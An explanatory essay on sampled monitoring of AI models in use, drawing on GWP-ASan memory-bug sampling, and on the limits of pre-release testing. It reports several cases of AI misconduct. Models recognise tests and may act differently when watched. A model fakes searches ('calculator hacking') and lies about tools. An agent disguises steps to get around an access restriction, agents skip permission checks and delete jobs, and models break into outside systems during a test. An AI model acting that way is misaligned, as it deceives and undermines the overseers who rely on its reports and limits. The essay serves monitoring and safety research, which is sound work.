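# Sampled monitoring of AI models in use, compared with testing before release

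## How software in use is checked by sampling

Sampled monitoring of an AI model means running an automated check on a random sample of what the model does for real users, then investigating whatever the check flags. Developers also test models before release, but a test suite usually holds thousands of prompts, while a popular service handles millions of conversations a day. Tests can easily miss a misbehavior that occurs once in a million conversations, which would then happen several times a day in use. It is an open question whether checking a small share of the traffic would find such a behavior, how soon, and how much it would cost.

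Since 2018, engineers at Google, and later at Apple, Meta and Mozilla (the maker of the Firefox browser), have looked for a class of rare and dangerous programming errors in ordinary software by checking a tiny random fraction of memory operations while real people use the programs. They have found thousands of errors that every other kind of check had missed. They also understand fairly well why the method works, so we can check whether each reason also applies to AI models.

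### Memory bugs and the price of full checking

A running program constantly requests blocks of memory of particular sizes from a component called the allocator, which returns each block's address (a pointer). The program gives back, or "frees", each block when it is done with it. The blocks come from a region of memory called the heap. Much of the code in browsers, operating systems and servers is written in C and C++, which do not force a program to stay within the blocks it was given.

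A buffer overflow happens when a program accesses memory outside the block it was given, for example by requesting room for 100 numbers and then writing a 101st. A use-after-free happens when a program accesses a block it has already given back, through a pointer that another part of the code kept. By then the allocator may have reassigned that memory, in which case the program reads or overwrites unrelated data.

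After a memory error, it is partly luck whether the program crashes, carries on with corrupted data, or gives an attacker a way in. When Chrome engineer Tsyrklevich described the problem in *GWP-ASan* (2019), memory errors made up over 60% of the high-severity vulnerabilities in Google's browser. If the program does crash, it often crashes in correct code far from the mistake, which makes these bugs very hard to track down.

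Some tools check every memory access. The best known is AddressSanitizer, or ASan, which adds the checks when a compiler builds the program. *AddressSanitizer*, a documentation page from the open-source compiler project LLVM, gives a typical slowdown of a factor of two, and Tsyrklevich put the average overhead at two to three times in both speed and memory. Users would not accept that much overhead, though testers can. ASan's designers also did not build its supporting code to withstand attackers, so a program that ships with it becomes easier to exploit. Chrome's developers did once ship a build with comparable full checking, but only to a small subset of users on the browser's most experimental channel.

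Teams run ASan in their tests and in fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of machine-generated inputs. This leaves the bugs that tests don't reach.

### How GWP-ASan works

A check that uses fewer resources builds on a technique from 1987. Processors control access to memory in units called pages, commonly 4 kilobytes in size, and the operating system can mark any page as off limits. A debugging tool named Electric Fence gave every allocation its own page, with forbidden pages beside it, and marked that page as forbidden too once the program freed the allocation. The processor then detected any access to a forbidden page. The method was precise but used too much memory and time to be practical. Serebryany, Denton and colleagues (2023), in *GWP-ASan*, estimate that rounding every small block up to whole pages can increase memory use a hundredfold, and that the extra calls to the operating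 system slow a program by a similar factor.

Those engineers, from Google, Apple, Mozilla and Meta among others, describe their own contribution modestly: they "added an 'if' statement to a 36-year-old idea". The "if" decides which allocations get the expensive treatment. Almost none do. (The name GWP-ASan joins Google-Wide Profiling, a system that samples programs to measure their performance, to AddressSanitizer. The tool is neither.) In its simple form it goes like this:

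1. Each thread of the program, meaning each strand of work that runs in parallel with the others, starts a counter at a random number between 1 and twice the sampling interval. If the interval is 1,000, the counter starts somewhere between 1 and 2,000.
2. Every allocation lowers the counter by one. As long as it stays above zero the allocation proceeds normally, so the usual cost is one subtraction and one comparison.
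3. At zero the counter restarts from a fresh random number, and this one allocation comes out of a small reserved pool. In the pool each usable page sits between two guard pages that are always off limits. The block goes at the left or the right edge of its page, at random, since the right edge exposes accesses past the end of the block and the left edge exposes accesses before its start.
4. When the program frees the block, its page becomes off limits too, until the pool needs the slot again.
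5. If the program touches a guard page or a freed page, the processor raises a fault. A handler catches the fault and writes a report, and in the basic version the program then stops.

GWP-ASan's reports are as valuable as its detection of bugs. An ordinary crash report usually carries one stack trace, a list of the function calls in progress at the moment of the crash. A GWP-ASan report on a use-after-free carries three, which show where the program allocated the memory, where it freed it, and where it later accessed it. Tsyrklevich describes a bug in Skia, a graphics library that Chrome uses, which had been crashing the browser on macOS for a while, in a different place each time. The traces showed one thread freeing a block while another used it, although both had first taken the same lock. A working lock admits only one thread at a time, so the lock itself had to be broken, which turned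 out to be the case.

The check misses some errors. Rules about how data must line up in memory sometimes leave a few bytes between the block and the guard page, and a small overrun can land there unnoticed. A very late use-after-free may hit a slot that the pool has already reused. The check can also produce false reports that make no sense, when an unrelated bug corrupts a pointer so that it lands on a guard page. This happened often enough on 32-bit machines, which have far fewer addresses, that Chrome's developers switched the tool off there. Chrome's security team still screens the reports before filing them. Over 120 days in 2023, 71% of the crashes became bug reports, excluding crashes in old system libraries and other companies' code.

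### How rarely the check runs

Trail of Bits' *Use GWP-ASan to detect exploits in production environments* reports timings for a small program that does little except allocate and free memory, which is close to the worst case for such a tool. The timings are rough, but they show the general pattern of the slowdown.

| Allocations guarded | Running time |
|---|---|
| None (tool off) | 0.07 seconds |
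| 1 in 1,000 | 0.09 seconds |
| 1 in 100 | 0.28 seconds |
| 1 in 10 | 2.1 seconds |
| All | 23.5 seconds |

Guarding every allocation made the program more than 300 times slower. Guarding one in a thousand increased its running time by about a third, and a program that spends most of its time on work other than allocating memory would slow down much less.

Companies choose low sampling rates, which keep overhead small. Meta's default in the Facebook and Messenger apps on Android is 1 in 1,000. LLVM's *GWP-ASan* gives a default of 1 in 5,000 allocations, with at most 16 guarded at a time. Android also samples processes. It turns the tool on in only 1 of every 128 launches of its system processes, which Android Open Source Project's *GWP-ASan and KFENCE* rounds to 1%. If LLVM's default rate then applied within those processes, any given allocation would have about a 1 in 640,000 chance of being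 guarded.

Only some processes, chosen at random, are sampled, for two reasons. First, having the sampling code in place can slow a program. In Chrome, some benchmarks that allocate heavily ran up to 5% slower however low the sampling rate was. Second, a user who keeps running into the same bug would otherwise see the same app crash repeatedly. With random selection, the next launch is very probably unguarded. Apple tunes its version so that there are on average 0.5 protected processes per device at any moment.

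The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has a variant called KFENCE that samples by time. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Electric-Fence (KFENCE)*, a timer runs for a set interval, 100 milliseconds by default, and KFENCE guards the next allocation after it expires. A kernel has to handle any workload, so its developers cannot predict how many allocations a second it will make. The timer limits the overhead even under a workload designed to cause trouble, but the sampled fraction falls when the system is busy. Once the pool for guarded blocks is three-quarters full, KFENCE does not guard another block from a place in the code that already has one in the pool, which leaves room for blocks from code that runs less often.

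Sampling more often does not always catch more. Tsyrklevich simulated a Chrome process that plays a YouTube video. At a rate of 1 in 1,000 with 16 slots, long-lived memory blocks soon filled every slot, and the tool could not guard any new ones for most of the process's life. At 1 in 8,000 with 64 slots, it sampled evenly throughout. Anyone limited to a fixed number of checks faces a similar problem, because using them up early leaves everything afterwards unchecked.

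### What it has found, and what it misses

Using GWP-ASan reports, engineers fixed more than 300 bugs in Google's server software in 2019, more than 450 in each of the next two years, more than 500 in 2022 and more than 550 in 2023. About four in five were use-after-frees. The rise could reflect more code, more machines or more diligent fixing, but the bugs don't appear to be running out.

By June 2023, Chrome's developers had filed 271 bugs from GWP-ASan reports and judged 176 of them possibly exploitable by an attacker. In 218 cases, the GWP-ASan report came before anyone had filed a bug for the same crash by other means, probably because developers can act on a single GWP-ASan report but seldom on a single ordinary crash report. They had resolved 243 of the bugs, including 168 that they fixed and 35 that they closed as not worth acting on or impossible to act on.

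By September 2023, Apple's system had filed 3,748 reports, and Serebryany and colleagues give a fix rate of 99%. That rate covers only 1,451 of the reports. Developers marked 2,270 others as duplicates, largely because the system files a new report for every combination of process and crash signature, so one bug in shared code can produce many reports. Another 27 concerned local experiments or code that somebody had just deleted. Of the 1,451 that remained, 1,438 led to a change in the code, and developers closed 13 without an answer. The 99% therefore measures how often developers who received a genuine, new report could work out what was wrong. The rate is remarkable, given that they usually could not reproduce the crash. Some of the bugs were in code that nobody had touched for over 20 years.

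The tool finds fewer bugs when fewer people run it. Mozilla's variant had found nine bugs in Firefox by 2023, when it ran only in the Nightly test version. The count was also low because volunteers had already cleared out many old bugs by running a slow, fully checked version of Firefox.

Tsyrklevich describes some typical reasons why testing missed these bugs. Some were race conditions, in which two threads collide only with particular timing. A fuzzer may never hit that timing, or may not hit it reliably enough for its result to be trusted. Other bugs appear only in configurations that the test machines don't have, or in user-interface code, which automated tests seldom exercise. Frequent bugs surfaced within hours of a new experimental build, while some rare ones had appeared only once among all users of the stable version.

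Serebryany and colleagues counted how often each bug had been reported in Google's servers, Android and Chrome. In each, roughly half the bugs had been reported once, a quarter between two and ten times, and very few hundreds of times. When half the bugs found have been seen only once, there are probably many more that nobody has seen yet. Statisticians can estimate how many from such counts, but the engineers give no estimate. They say that they do not know how many bugs remain, and that the tool finds frequent bugs and misses most of the others.

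Later security fixes in Firefox hint at how many bugs can remain in a heavily tested program. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, the browser's developers shipped 20 to 30 security fixes a month through 2025, then 423 in April 2026 after they began using AI models to search the code. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found 271 of the bugs (the match with Chrome's number is a coincidence). Some had been there for 15 or 20 years. These bugs are only partly comparable to the ones sampling finds, because some were not heap errors and several require a malicious server or an attacker who already controls part of the browser. Sampling detects only bugs that occur in real use, so it can't catch one that only an attacker would trigger until an attacker does so.

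GWP-ASan is not a defense against attacks, and its makers say so. It guards only a small sample of memory blocks, so if someone exploits a bug once, against one victim, the chance that the affected block is guarded is one in thousands or worse. In the default mode for Android apps, according to Android Developers' *GWP-ASan*, the tool records a report when it detects a bad access, then lets the corruption go ahead so that the app keeps running. The report doesn't protect the person who hit the bug at the time, but it can lead to a fix that protects all users later.

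### Five conditions for sampling to work

Sampling is a good trade-off for memory bugs because they have several features that an AI model may or may not share. Each feature needs to be tested for separately.

Once a block has its guard pages, a bad access almost always causes a fault, and a fault almost always means that something is wrong. Almost all the uncertainty is in whether random sampling picked the right block. A program that reads an AI model's conversations has no such hardware to rely on. It has to judge text, so it will miss some real misbehavior and flag some harmless exchanges. Somebody has to measure both error rates, and for a rare misbehavior there are few real cases to measure with.

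Sampling also relies on memory bugs recurring across many machines. According to a comment in the sample code from Android Developers, if a few thousand users each trigger a bug once, one report will arrive. The Linux kernel documentation describes the same effect in terms of total running time, which a large fleet of machines accumulates quickly. AI looks promising in this respect, since one model serves millions of people, who are all exposed to its flaws. But while two crashes with the same stack trace are plainly the same bug, it is much harder to tell whether two bad conversations are the same failure, and sampling has little chance of catching a misbehavior that takes a given form only once.

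At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the tool misses 999 occurrences of an error for each one it catches. Companies accept this because most occurrences cause a crash or nothing noticeable. The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot that occasionally invents a citation, but not to an AI system that wipes a hospital's records. When even one occurrence is unacceptable, sampling is the wrong kind of safeguard, however good the check, because it detects failures only after they happen.

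Developers can fix what they find because the report leads them to the cause. The volunteers' version of Firefox showed that developers could repair almost every use-after-free if they had traces of both the free and the use. In the mailing-list thread that Lee (2024) started with *GWP-ASan is generally available for 64-bit Android*, a colleague reports that the first bug the tool caught in WebView, which displays web pages inside Android apps, took a couple of days to fix. A flagged conversation is a good record of what an AI model did, but it doesn't show what in the training produced the behavior, and there is no faulty line of code to correct.

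Last, a memory bug behaves the same whether or not anyone is sampling, so this month's detection rate is a fair guide to next month's. But people who misuse an AI model can change their methods when they notice a monitor, and a capable model might start to behave differently when it expects to be monitored.

### The same arithmetic for an AI model

A release test is any evaluation of an AI model before it is put into use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes most release tests as sets of prompts that evaluators wrote, generated or picked because they are difficult or likely to provoke a failure. Such tests show how a model behaves under stress, but they show much less about how often a failure will occur in ordinary use.

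A monitor is a program, usually another AI model, that reads records of a model's behavior and flags suspected misbehavior. For a chatbot, the record is a conversation. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Its record, called a trajectory, contains everything from one task, including messages, tool calls and any visible reasoning. Sampled monitoring means running the monitor on a randomly chosen fraction of the records from real use.

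A hypothetical service has 10 million conversations a day, and one in a million contains a certain kind of misbehavior. This fraction is the misbehavior's prevalence, p. The monitor reads a random 1% of conversations, which is the sampling rate, q. It flags 80% of the cases of this misbehavior that it reads, which is its recall, r, and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, which is its false alarm rate. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI set the threshold at which they could expect to detect a new misbehavior in ChatGPT traffic at about 0.003%, or 30 in a million, which is 30 times the prevalence in this example.

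How many cases will the monitor catch? Three things have to happen for a conversation to end up as a catch. The misbehavior has to occur in it, which has probability p. The lottery has to pick it. Because the draw ignores what the conversation contains, it picks a bad one as readily as a good one, with probability q. Then the monitor has to flag it, with probability r. The chance of all three is p × q × r, and over n conversations the expected number of catches is

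n × p × q × r

With the example's numbers, that is 10,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.08 catches a day. The misbehavior happens about ten times a day, the monitor reads one case about every ten days, and it flags one about every twelve and a half days. These averages hold even if the cases come in clusters, because expected values add whether or not the events are related. Clusters only make the actual count vary more.

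The same formula applies to GWP-ASan, but with very different values. Its r is close to 1 and its q is usually far below 1%, but it still catches bugs because n is so large. A single Chrome process that stays open for weeks can make tens of billions of allocations. Conversations with an AI model are far fewer, and each one takes much more work to check. A better monitor would also help little in the example, since perfect recall would raise the catch only from 0.08 to 0.1 a day. Reading every conversation would multiply the catch by a hundred.

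The formula applies only if n counts just the conversations the monitor can see. The monitor may miss whole parts of a model's use, such as customers whose records the developer does not keep, and a higher sampling rate cannot make up for that. The formula also leaves out false alarms from harmless conversations. The monitor checks almost 100,000 harmless conversations a day and wrongly flags about 100, so it will have raised about 1,250 false alarms by the time it catches one real case.

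## What testing before release can show

The same arithmetic applies to a release test. If each test conversation has a chance p × r of producing a case that the monitor flags, the chance of at least one flagged case in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p × r)^n

A test of 100,000 conversations has about an 8% chance of producing at least one flagged case of the example's misbehavior, and a test of a million has about a 55% chance. The developer would need about 3.7 million conversations to reach 95%.

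A clean result is therefore weak evidence that the model behaves well. A test of 100,000 conversations, no more than the live monitor reads in a day, would find no misbehavior 92% of the time, even though the model does misbehave. A test of a million conversations would be more likely to find it, but would also produce about 1,000 false alarms for somebody to sort through.

Even these odds make the test look better than it is. They hold only if the test prompts resemble what real users write and the model behaves the same way in a test as in use, and both conditions often fail.

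### Rare situations and rare replies

A failure can be rare because the situation that triggers it seldom comes up, or because the model handles a common situation badly only once in many tries. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a different reply each time. Most tests try each prompt only once or a few times.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 plainly harmful requests to five small models, without any of the tricks people use to get around safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most probable reply, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When the researchers drew 10,000 random replies to each request, 74% got at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of the increase may come from mistakes by the automated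 judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would report a harmful answer to about 63% of the requests even if every reply were harmless. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that this judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's replies.

### Prompts chosen because they are hard

Because evaluators favor difficult prompts, their tests may not show whether a new model will misbehave more or less often than the last one.

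Challenging Prompts, one of OpenAI's standard tests, consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Figures from Williams and colleagues show that its results can differ widely from real use. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe replies to the test's prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but the rate of such replies in real traffic fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000. None of the four models tested gave an unsafe reply to the prompts about extremism, although the rate of such replies in real traffic rose more than fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

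### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify complete records as coming from tests or from real use. It labeled 98.9–100% of the records from each kind of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real conversations. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. The tests ranged from mathematics problems to scenarios that tempt a model to scheme, so the problem isn't limited to a few poorly designed tests.

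A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning. In tests of alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend), the model stated that it was in such a test in 1.2–26.8% of records, compared with 0.018% in real use. It reasoned about the oversight process more generally, which the researchers call metagaming, in 62–76% of the test records, compared with 0.12% in real use.

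The evidence that recognizing a test changes a model's behavior is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) is a benchmark of hazardous tasks for models that chat or control a simulated robot. On it, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, and in 39% of the others. The two groups of episodes may differ in other ways, though, because an obvious hazard both looks like a test and is easier to refuse. In one episode, a model's reasoning stated that it was in a simulated test and that the correct answer might be to refuse, but the model then poured the substance anyway.

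Experiments that add or remove a model's awareness of being tested give better evidence of whether that awareness changes its behavior. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes three such experiments, which had conflicting results. Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about a test made models less likely to act covertly, and Aranguri and Bloom found that it made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. But Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found only a limited effect in several open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), Nayan, Kumar and colleagues ran eight experiments on 37 open-weight models and concluded that no single awareness score can be used as a measure of safety in real use.

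Even if a model never mentions being tested, developers can't rule out that it behaves differently during tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to add certain annotations to its code only during tests. The model sometimes added them without writing anything about a test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes the same limit in its own measurements, which compare how often a model mentions testing in evaluations and in real traffic.

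### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation tries to solve the problems of unrealistic prompts and evaluation awareness together, by building the test from real use. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies, with an automated audit, for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has catalogued yet.
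4. Fix a grading procedure for each known kind, count how often it occurs, and use that rate as the forecast for real use.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real traffic and compare.

The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior, of which eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of self-harm, and nine mostly concern dishonest or evasive conduct, such as inventing the results of a tool. They left out business customers, coding agents, software that calls the models directly, and conversations with attached files, so the results provide little evidence about those uses. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes, though they had improved the simulation after the model's release. Their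 forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

The simulation was good at predicting whether a misbehavior would become more or less common. It could be compared with Challenging Prompts in only 13 cases where the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of these (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were in the extremism category, where its prompts never produced a failure, so it predicted no change. Across all 27 comparable cases, including those where the rate barely moved, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

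The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 and says the largest errors can be roughly ten times that.

However, forecasting that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one takes much less work and did about as well as the simulation. The researchers had predicted that their simulation would do better. For GPT-5.4, the simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The table shows two of the simulation's best categories and two of its worst, in cases per 100,000 replies.

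| Misbehavior | Old model's rate | Simulation's forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was the better guide in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues reasonably care most about the large changes. But a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change that much, and so can't use the simulation only for those categories.

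The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite its replies in real conversations. This would have removed the error if the cause had been a change in what users asked for. Most of the error remained, so the cause was the simulated environment. The team had run the model through different software from the live product, a mismatch it has since corrected. Without such mismatches, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

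The audit in step 3 did better with the same behavior. It would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. Calculator hacking is the only significant new kind of misalignment the researchers know of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behavior, found in retrospect.

Replaying real conversations also made the test much harder to recognize. GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

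Agents are harder to simulate because their work depends on files and online services that keep changing. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools in about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. When that model had only basic information, its simulations were mistaken for real in 11.6% of side-by-side comparisons. Access to the original record, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services raised this to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. OpenAI has since used simulation to test GPT-6 Astra, which received roughly half as many flags for more serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol in more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, though the company notes that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests show.

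Outside researchers generally can't run such a test on recent traffic because only the developers hold the conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges in a companion post. Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that dates from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, which is still small enough to separate common failures from uncommon ones.

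Simulation does not solve the shortage of trials. OpenAI puts the limit of its approach at about 1 case in 200,000 messages, and the misbehavior in the example is at least five times rarer.

### Searching for rare failures

Some methods estimate rare failures without waiting for them to turn up. One is to extrapolate from the most extreme cases in a test. A prompt that has never produced a bad reply may still have a small chance of doing so, which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call its elicitation probability. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest of these probabilities gives a rough idea of the worst prompt in a thousand. The way the top values climb can then suggest what the worst prompt in 100,000 would look like. The method works like this:

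1. Estimate the elicitation probability P of each test prompt, either by drawing many replies or by computing the probability of a particular bad reply directly.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log P), which rises as P rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share of prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share against the score. Statistical theory suggests that the extreme end of many distributions is nearly straight on this scale.
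4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n, where n is the number of prompts expected after release, and convert the score there back to a probability.

The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In most of these experiments, the failure was producing one specific harmful sentence, whose probability is easier to compute than that of all possible harmful answers. Each forecast line was fitted to only ten points, so luck in the choice of test prompts matters a lot. The method also assumes that later prompts come from the same mix as the test prompts, so it doesn't account for users who adapt their approach to the model.

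Importance sampling estimates how often a rare failure occurs by searching for inputs that make it more likely, then correcting for that search. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried it on very small models, for outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It beat both plain sampling and a method that extrapolates from the model's internal values. The extrapolation method can be biased because it treats parts of those values as independent when they may only be uncorrelated (*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, 2026).

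Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the replies rather than the prompts. They make an unsafe copy of the model by shifting its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers, and draw replies from the copy. They then weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Suppose the copy answers harmfully half the time, and each harmful reply is 5,000 times as probable from the copy as from the original. Each harmful reply then counts as 1/5,000, so the original model's estimated rate of harmful replies is half of that, or 1 in 10,000.

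The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than plain sampling for the same accuracy, and could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. Using it, the researchers estimated that Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings raised that chance to 19%. The lowest estimates are hard to check because the researchers compared their results with only 10,000 replies from plain sampling per prompt. The method also needs access to the model's internals, and so far they have tried it only on single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering.

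Behavior posterior sampling aims to produce examples of a rare failure in the same proportions as the model would naturally. A developer could use these to see what forms the failure takes, which an estimated rate doesn't show, and to build better tests for it. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) compared methods for this sampling. To have correct answers to compare against, they drew 50 million replies from a small model to each of 20 real user prompts. They then used simple text searches to find seven behaviors in the replies, such as swearing or mentioning goblins. The 21 tasks they chose cover probabilities from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

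No method both took little computing power and produced examples like natural ones. Giving the model special instructions took little computing power, but the resulting examples differed from natural ones, and adding more computing power stopped helping after about 100,000 runs of the model. Results from training the model on natural examples kept improving, but this method requires finding those examples by brute force first.

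Even after nearly four million runs, the most accurate method's estimates of a behavior's probability were off by a factor of about four on average. Simply counting cases would have been more accurate by then, because about three million of those runs were ordinary replies. Those replies would contain around 30 cases of even the rarest behavior, enough to estimate its rate to within about 20%. Methods that do poorly on swearing in replies of 50 tokens (a few dozen words) are not ready to produce realistic examples of an agent going wrong over hundreds of steps.

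### Advantages over live monitoring

Unlike a live monitor, a release test can expose a failure before it harms any user, while the developer can still retrain the model, add safeguards or cancel the release. This advantage depends on containing the test. Xun and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

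Testers can also create dangerous situations on purpose. If a failure is rare because its trigger hardly ever comes up, a tester who thinks of the trigger can try it a thousand times in an afternoon, changing one detail at a time. Monitoring can't catch the failure until a user happens to supply the trigger. This is why, for severe but very rare harms, OpenAI still relies on adversarial tests and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model fail. But testers can't create a situation they haven't thought of, and creating situations helps much less when the trigger is an ordinary request that goes wrong once in a million tries.

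## Choosing which traffic to check, and how often

A monitor on live traffic can catch failures that no tester thought of, but only in the records it reads. In the running example, it reads 100,000 of the day's 10 million conversations. The developer must decide what counts as one record, which parts of the model's use the monitor can see, what fraction it reads, and whether some records should be more likely to be selected than others. These choices can increase the number of failures caught by a factor of ten or more.

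### Messages, trajectories and accounts

A single message, or a single step by an agent, is the smallest record a monitor can read and takes the least work to check, but some misbehavior unfolds over many steps. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes an agent that ran into an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. The agent disguised suspicious content and assembled a piece of code in small steps, so that no single step looked obviously wrong, before it switched to an approach that respected the restriction. A monitor that reads a random 1% of steps has a 1 in 10 billion chance of reading all of five particular steps, compared with 1 in 100 if it reads a random 1% of whole trajectories.

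A developer can also sample single steps but show the monitor everything that came before them. This history is usually already in the prompt, because the software that runs an agent resends it to the model at every step. If the developer samples 0.2% of steps, the monitor has a 63% chance of checking at least one step of a 500-step task, compared with 0.2% if the developer samples whole tasks at the same rate. But the monitor can't see what happens after a sampled step, so it may read only the harmless start of a task that ends badly. A sampling rate therefore means little unless the developer also states whether it applies to steps or whole tasks.

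Some misuse can be seen only by looking at an account's requests over weeks. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described how it monitors them in a Risk Report published in August 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for security specialists, Anthropic has seen attackers use a customer's stolen account or access key against that same customer, and it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. A cyberattack or an attempt to develop a biological weapon can likewise consist of requests that each look harmless.

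If an account makes 300 requests in a month, a monitor that reads 1% of requests will see about three of them, which is probably too few to show a pattern. To see one, the developer would have to pick accounts at random, read everything in them, and keep the records long enough to do so. Anthropic is moving toward keeping records for 30 days on its most capable models, which conflicts with the wishes of customers who now have it keep nothing.

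Larger units also make the sample less varied. If the monitor draws 100,000 conversations one at a time from a service with many millions of users, the sample covers nearly as many people. If it draws whole accounts with 100 conversations each, the same number of conversations covers only 1,000 people. The expected number of failures caught is the same, but they tend to come in clusters from the same accounts, and the sample is more likely to entirely miss a failure that affects only a few users.

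### Traffic the monitor can't see

The Risk Report describes a case where no sampling rate would have helped. An employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and the monitoring did not cover those agents either. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, which are programs people had set to run on the cluster.

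As ai.rud.is points out, people noticed these agents only because of the damage. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but the company has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks.

In another case, Anthropic had kept transcripts that it could check later. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from contractors who give feedback on the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treats this as the most serious disclosure in the Risk Report. About 50,000 people had access, and the setting that switched off the filters also switched off the log of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 review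 the retained transcripts. The model flagged 62, not counting deliberate tests of the safeguards, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse. Stored transcripts let a developer at least partly fill a gap in monitoring afterwards.

The traffic a monitor misses is seldom a random sample. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents misses less than 0.1% of their traffic, but Tarre reports that the missed traffic comes mainly from custom-built or local setups. These setups may give an agent unusual permissions or lack the usual restrictions, so a developer can't assume that the model behaves the same way there as elsewhere.

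### One rate or several

The simplest rule gives every conversation the same chance. Uniform sampling requires no guess about where misbehavior occurs, and the share of bad conversations in the sample directly estimates their share in all traffic. The developer can work out the necessary rate by rearranging the formula for expected catches:

q = desired catches per day ÷ (n × p × r)

In the example, the monitor would have to read about 1.8% of conversations (180,000 a day) to catch one case a week, and 12.5% (1.25 million a day) to catch one case a day.

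A smaller service needs to sample a larger share of its traffic. If it has 100,000 conversations a day and the same rate of misbehavior, a monitor that reads all of them catches an average of 0.08 cases a day, the same as the large service's 1% sample. If the monitor read only 1%, it would catch one case every three and a half years, or slightly less, on average.

Stratified sampling divides the traffic into groups in advance, for example by product or by the tools the model can use, and sets a separate sampling rate for each. Suppose that 5% of the example's conversations involve tools, and that these contain half of the ten daily cases. With the same 100,000 reads, the monitor could check 80,000 of the 500,000 tool conversations (16%) and 20,000 of the other 9.5 million (0.21%). It would then catch about 0.65 cases a day instead of 0.08.

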